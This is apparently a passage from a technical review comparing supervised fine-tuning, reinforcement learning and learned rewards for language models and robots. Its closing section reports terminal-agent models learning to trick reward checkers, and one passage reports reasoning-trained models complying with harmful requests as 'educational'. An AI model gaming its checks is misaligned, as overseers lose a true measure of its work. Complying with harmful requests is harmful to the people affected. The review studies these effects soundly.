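In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always stated the rule. In the navigation task, the model followed written instructions through real streets. Its actions were compass directions such as "northeast" during training and turns such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. Two other tests kept the rules but changed the pictures, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities.

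| Change | Input | Before | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card values | Text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values | Pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words (accuracy per step) | Text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words (accuracy per step) | Pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the suits | Pictures | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | Pictures | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

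Every score rose with RL and fell with SFT. But the gains with new card values were small, and the model still failed at least 85% of those games. The per-step navigation scores also make the model look more reliable than it is. At 91.8% per step, a model with independent errors would complete only about 42% of ten-step routes.

The checker returned a score and a description of what was wrong with the answer, and the model could then try again. With the same amount of computation, RL raised the score under the new card values by 6.0 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.5 points when it had one.

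SFT was still necessary. Without it, every RL run on the card game failed because the original model wrote long, rambling responses that the checker could not extract an answer from. Too much SFT was also harmful, because RL could not correct a model that had already overfitted to the training rule.

Chu and colleagues tested the trained models unchanged, so they didn't optimise the reward again under the new rules. The experiment compares two ways of training a policy. Because the researchers supplied the reward, the experiment can't show whether a machine could have learned it.

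### Why the copied model ignored the rule

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They gave models prompts with a new rule but marked the answers by the old one. A Llama model trained by SFT scored 68% on this test, almost the same as the 71% it scored under the training rule. It could still play the game but was ignoring the new rule in the prompt. Every training prompt had stated the same rule, so the model could predict the answers without using it, much as a robot can ignore its instructions when each camera view appears with only one task.

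They then varied the values of the face cards during training and always stated these values in the prompt. They also tried recordings that include a *chain of thought*, the written steps that lead to an answer. The table gives success rates for the Llama model.

| Training | All face cards 10 (as in basic SFT) | All face cards 5 | 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
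| SFT, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, chains of thought | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT, both | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Training on varied rules was enough when the new values were small. It helped little with the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, which also requires arithmetic with card values that never occur in training. For that rule, the training examples also had to include the working. With both changes, SFT did better than RL on every test in the table except the one with five cards.

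These results are strong evidence that SFT can do more than memorise. They are weaker evidence that a reward is unnecessary, because the researchers took the chains of thought from another model that they had first trained by RL on the same game, and discarded its wrong answers. They also chose the best version of each model by its average on these same tests, which probably makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

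### Longer training and more examples

Two later studies trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 20,000 maths problems with long chains of thought. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model was much better at maths, but it improved little on other subjects and became worse at following instructions. With further passes, most of these scores recovered and then rose above their starting level. After eight passes, the model's score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44% to 63%.

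Repetition mattered more than variety. With the number of training steps fixed, the model scored 60% on the science questions after eight passes through 2,500 problems, but 47% after one pass through 20,000. Training on chains of thought from a simple arithmetic game raised the science score to 53%, so the model must have learned something more general than facts about mathematics. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Weaker models given the same data tended to copy only the length of the answers. The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes".

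Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared SFT with RL directly. They point out that RL usually trains on far more answers than SFT. In their setup, RL generated eight answers to each maths problem, while ordinary SFT used one. RL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on twelve broader reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem matched RL in maths but scored lower on the broader tests.

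Running SFT on as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 *incorrect* answers closed the rest, perhaps because many of them contain good steps before the mistake. SFT on the best mixture of training data did better than RL.

Larger datasets also contain more of the rarer methods for solving a problem, and models trained on them used those methods more often in other subjects. Hou and colleagues support this with a theorem about a very small network. In their model, RL learns all correct methods equally well because each earns the same reward, while SFT learns a method reliably only if it appears often enough in the demonstrations.

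But 90% of the data in that best mixture came from a model that had been trained with RL. So SFT did better than RL partly by imitating an RL-trained model. This recipe is useful to an engineer who has such a model, but not to one who has only human demonstrations.

### What the reward contributes

Besides using a reward, RL differs from SFT by training on *on-policy data*, meaning answers that the current version of the model generates. These answers can matter more than the scoring formula.

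In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that RL preserved a model's old abilities much better than SFT when both reached the same level of skill on a new task. How much the model forgot depended mainly on how far its answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. RL tends to move them less because it reinforces answers the model already gives.

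A small experiment with images of digits separated this effect from the training method. The network was trained to classify digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. SFT on arbitrary correct labels caused a lot of forgetting, but SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL.

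*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model regularly generated new training data, but severe forgetting when all the data came from the initial model. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason more briefly and found that training on fresh samples from the current model preserved accuracy, while training on a fixed dataset reduced it.

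Lin and colleagues found that their models followed the new rules well at the start of SFT but lost this ability as training went on. Part of what looked like a failure to generalise was therefore the loss of an existing ability to follow instructions. Keeping the model close to its starting point helped, though less than varying the rules did.

Training on on-policy data requires some way to tell good answers from bad ones. DAgger had the demonstrator correct the clone's actions, and most of these experiments use a checker for a similar purpose. Once the checker has selected the good answers, SFT can often learn from them about as well as RL. Researchers still disagree about how best to combine SFT and RL. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that SFT helps later RL mainly when the original model is weak. It also cites a study that traced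 some reported improvements over plain SFT followed by RL to software bugs, and found that the plain sequence did best once the bugs were fixed.

### Learning the reward from demonstrations

No program can check whether a poem is good, so for tasks like this engineers can learn a reward from people's preferences, as Swamy and colleagues did with summaries, or from examples of good work. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) repeats the classical argument that an inferred reward lets an agent adapt its behaviour.

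A language model trained by SFT already contains a reward of sorts. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, token-by-token SFT is equivalent to a form of IQ-Learn. When the model adds a token, the next state is certain, so without discounting the formulas for IQ-Learn give

$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - V(s').$$

The last two terms are potential shaping and cancel over a complete answer, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. The reward therefore ranks complete answers to a prompt by how likely the clone is to write them. It restates the policy, and a reward of this kind failed in the two-room example when the electrician swapped the wires. Changing dynamics aren't a problem for text, because adding a token always has the same effect. But the reward still contains no information about good answers beyond what the clone already has. The paper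 uses it to give the clone practice by training it further on its own text.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier et al., 2024) also builds on IQ-Learn. Its method adds a term to the SFT loss that links the values of successive tokens, so training takes account of the whole sequence. Even when training used only fixed sets of demonstrations and generated no new text, the method improved on SFT in task performance and kept the model's answers more varied. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) trained a separate reward model from demonstrations, an approach that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls alignment from demonstration. The reward model worked well for picking the best of several answers.

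Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, applied the idea to reasoning. Their demonstrations consist of questions and expert answers without the reasoning in between. A model that reasons before it answers could reach the same answer in countless ways, so computing the probability of an expert answer would mean adding up all of them. Cai and colleagues avoid this by training a critic alongside the policy, as in GAIL:

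1. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. The critic sees this answer and the expert's, and says which is the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns a reward for being right, the policy earns one for being mistaken for the expert, and both can earn part of the reward for a tie.

An earlier version, in which the critic judged one answer at a time, was unstable. As the policy improved, the critic's judgments became no better than chance, so its rewards became noise.

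They compared their method with SFT and other ways of learning without a checker. It beat the best of these by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic game like the one above, by 8.2 points on harder mathematics, and by 19.1 points on poetry, measured by how often another language model preferred its poems to the expert's. In the arithmetic game it nearly matched RL with a checker. This is good evidence that a reward learned from demonstrations can replace a given one. These results don't show that the reward carries over to new contexts, because each test used the same kind of task as the training. The method also compares each answer with an expert's, so it can't train the policy on questions that no expert has answered.

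A critic can also learn to recognise the expert's style rather than the quality of the reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against this by adding the policy's own reasoning to the good examples when its final answer agrees with the expert's, and expert reasoning with inserted errors to the bad examples. Style then becomes a weaker predictor of quality. However, comparing final answers works only where the right answer is fairly definite.

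### Using a policy as a judge

Policies trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also judge answers using their *implicit reward*, as in the tests by Razin and colleagues. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model...*, compared this implicit reward with a separate, explicit reward model. Both fitted the training preferences about equally well. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at worst.

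This favours learning an explicit reward, but the average difference is small and concerns only how well each model judges answers. The difference also fits Razin and colleagues' explanation that policies rely too much on particular words, so it doesn't establish that rewards are simpler than policies.

### Robots that practise in simulation

Robot researchers now fine-tune *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *Beyond Imitation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, February 2026; unrelated to the language-model paper of that name) compared three ways of fine-tuning them. The first was SFT on 20 to 50 real demonstrations of each task. The second added 1,000 simulated demonstrations. The third started with the second method, then used RL in the simulator while keeping an SFT loss on the real demonstrations.

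One model was tested on how well it could put objects in a bowl with a real robot arm. In the unfamiliar conditions, either the objects were of new kinds, or the arm started 5 centimetres from its usual position and turned by 30 degrees.

| Training | Familiar conditions | New objects | New starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, real demonstrations | 71.9% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| SFT, real and simulated | 68.8% | 31.3% | 55.0% |
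| SFT, then RL in simulation | 81.3% | 56.3% | 70.0% |

In familiar conditions, each policy's results differed by about 19 points between its two test sessions, which was more than the gaps between the three policies. The differences between policies were much clearer with new objects. The RL policy kept 69% of its original success rate, compared with 45% for SFT with simulated demonstrations and 35% for SFT with real ones. With new starting positions, most of the improvement in robustness came from the simulated demonstrations, and RL added less.

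The researchers wrote the rewards by hand. In a drawer-opening task, for example, the robot earned points for bringing its gripper close to the handle, for how far the drawer was open, and for finishing. So this study, too, tests the use of a reward rather than whether a robot could learn one.

A later version, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (2026), tests whether RL did better only because it produced better data. The researchers recorded an RL-trained policy opening the drawer in simulation and used these recordings for SFT, with roughly the same amount of simulated experience. Success on the real robot rose from 10% to 20%, while RL reached 65%. On the bowl task, copying an RL-trained expert reached 75%, much closer to RL's 81%.

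The drawer result differs from the findings for language models, where SFT on data from an RL-trained model could match RL. Compounding error may explain part of the difference, because recordings of successes may never show how to recover when the gripper slips off the handle. But the evidence is limited, with one trained policy per condition and only 20 attempts for the main drawer result.

Demonstrations were still essential. RL failed completely without prior SFT on the tasks, and a policy trained only in simulation succeeded 6% of the time on the real robot.

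### When the score stops measuring quality

If a policy optimises a learned reward for long enough, its score can keep rising while its answers get worse. This is *reward over-optimisation*, and it happens for the same reason that a planner with a slightly wrong reward chooses overrated plans. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large reward model stand in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised policies against the smaller ones. For RL, the true score followed

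$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $R$ is the improvement over the starting policy and $d$ measures how far the policy has moved. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ is separate from the penalty weight above. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true score peaks at $d \approx 2.7$ and is back where it started at $d \approx 7.4$. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline.

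An engineer cannot tell from the learned score alone when quality peaks. Stopping early helps, but knowing when to stop requires an independent measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements.

A checker can have the same problem if it accepts wrong answers. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) trained models to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, with rewards from checkers that the models could trick. During RL, the training reward and the scores on familiar tests rose while performance on other tasks fell, so testing on more tasks of the familiar kind would have missed the decline.

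The researchers then started RL from a model trained on a wider range of demonstrations and left everything else unchanged. Performance on the other tasks now improved, whether the checker gave credit only for complete success or also for partial success. They think a model with the skills to solve a task properly is less likely to discover a trick during RL.
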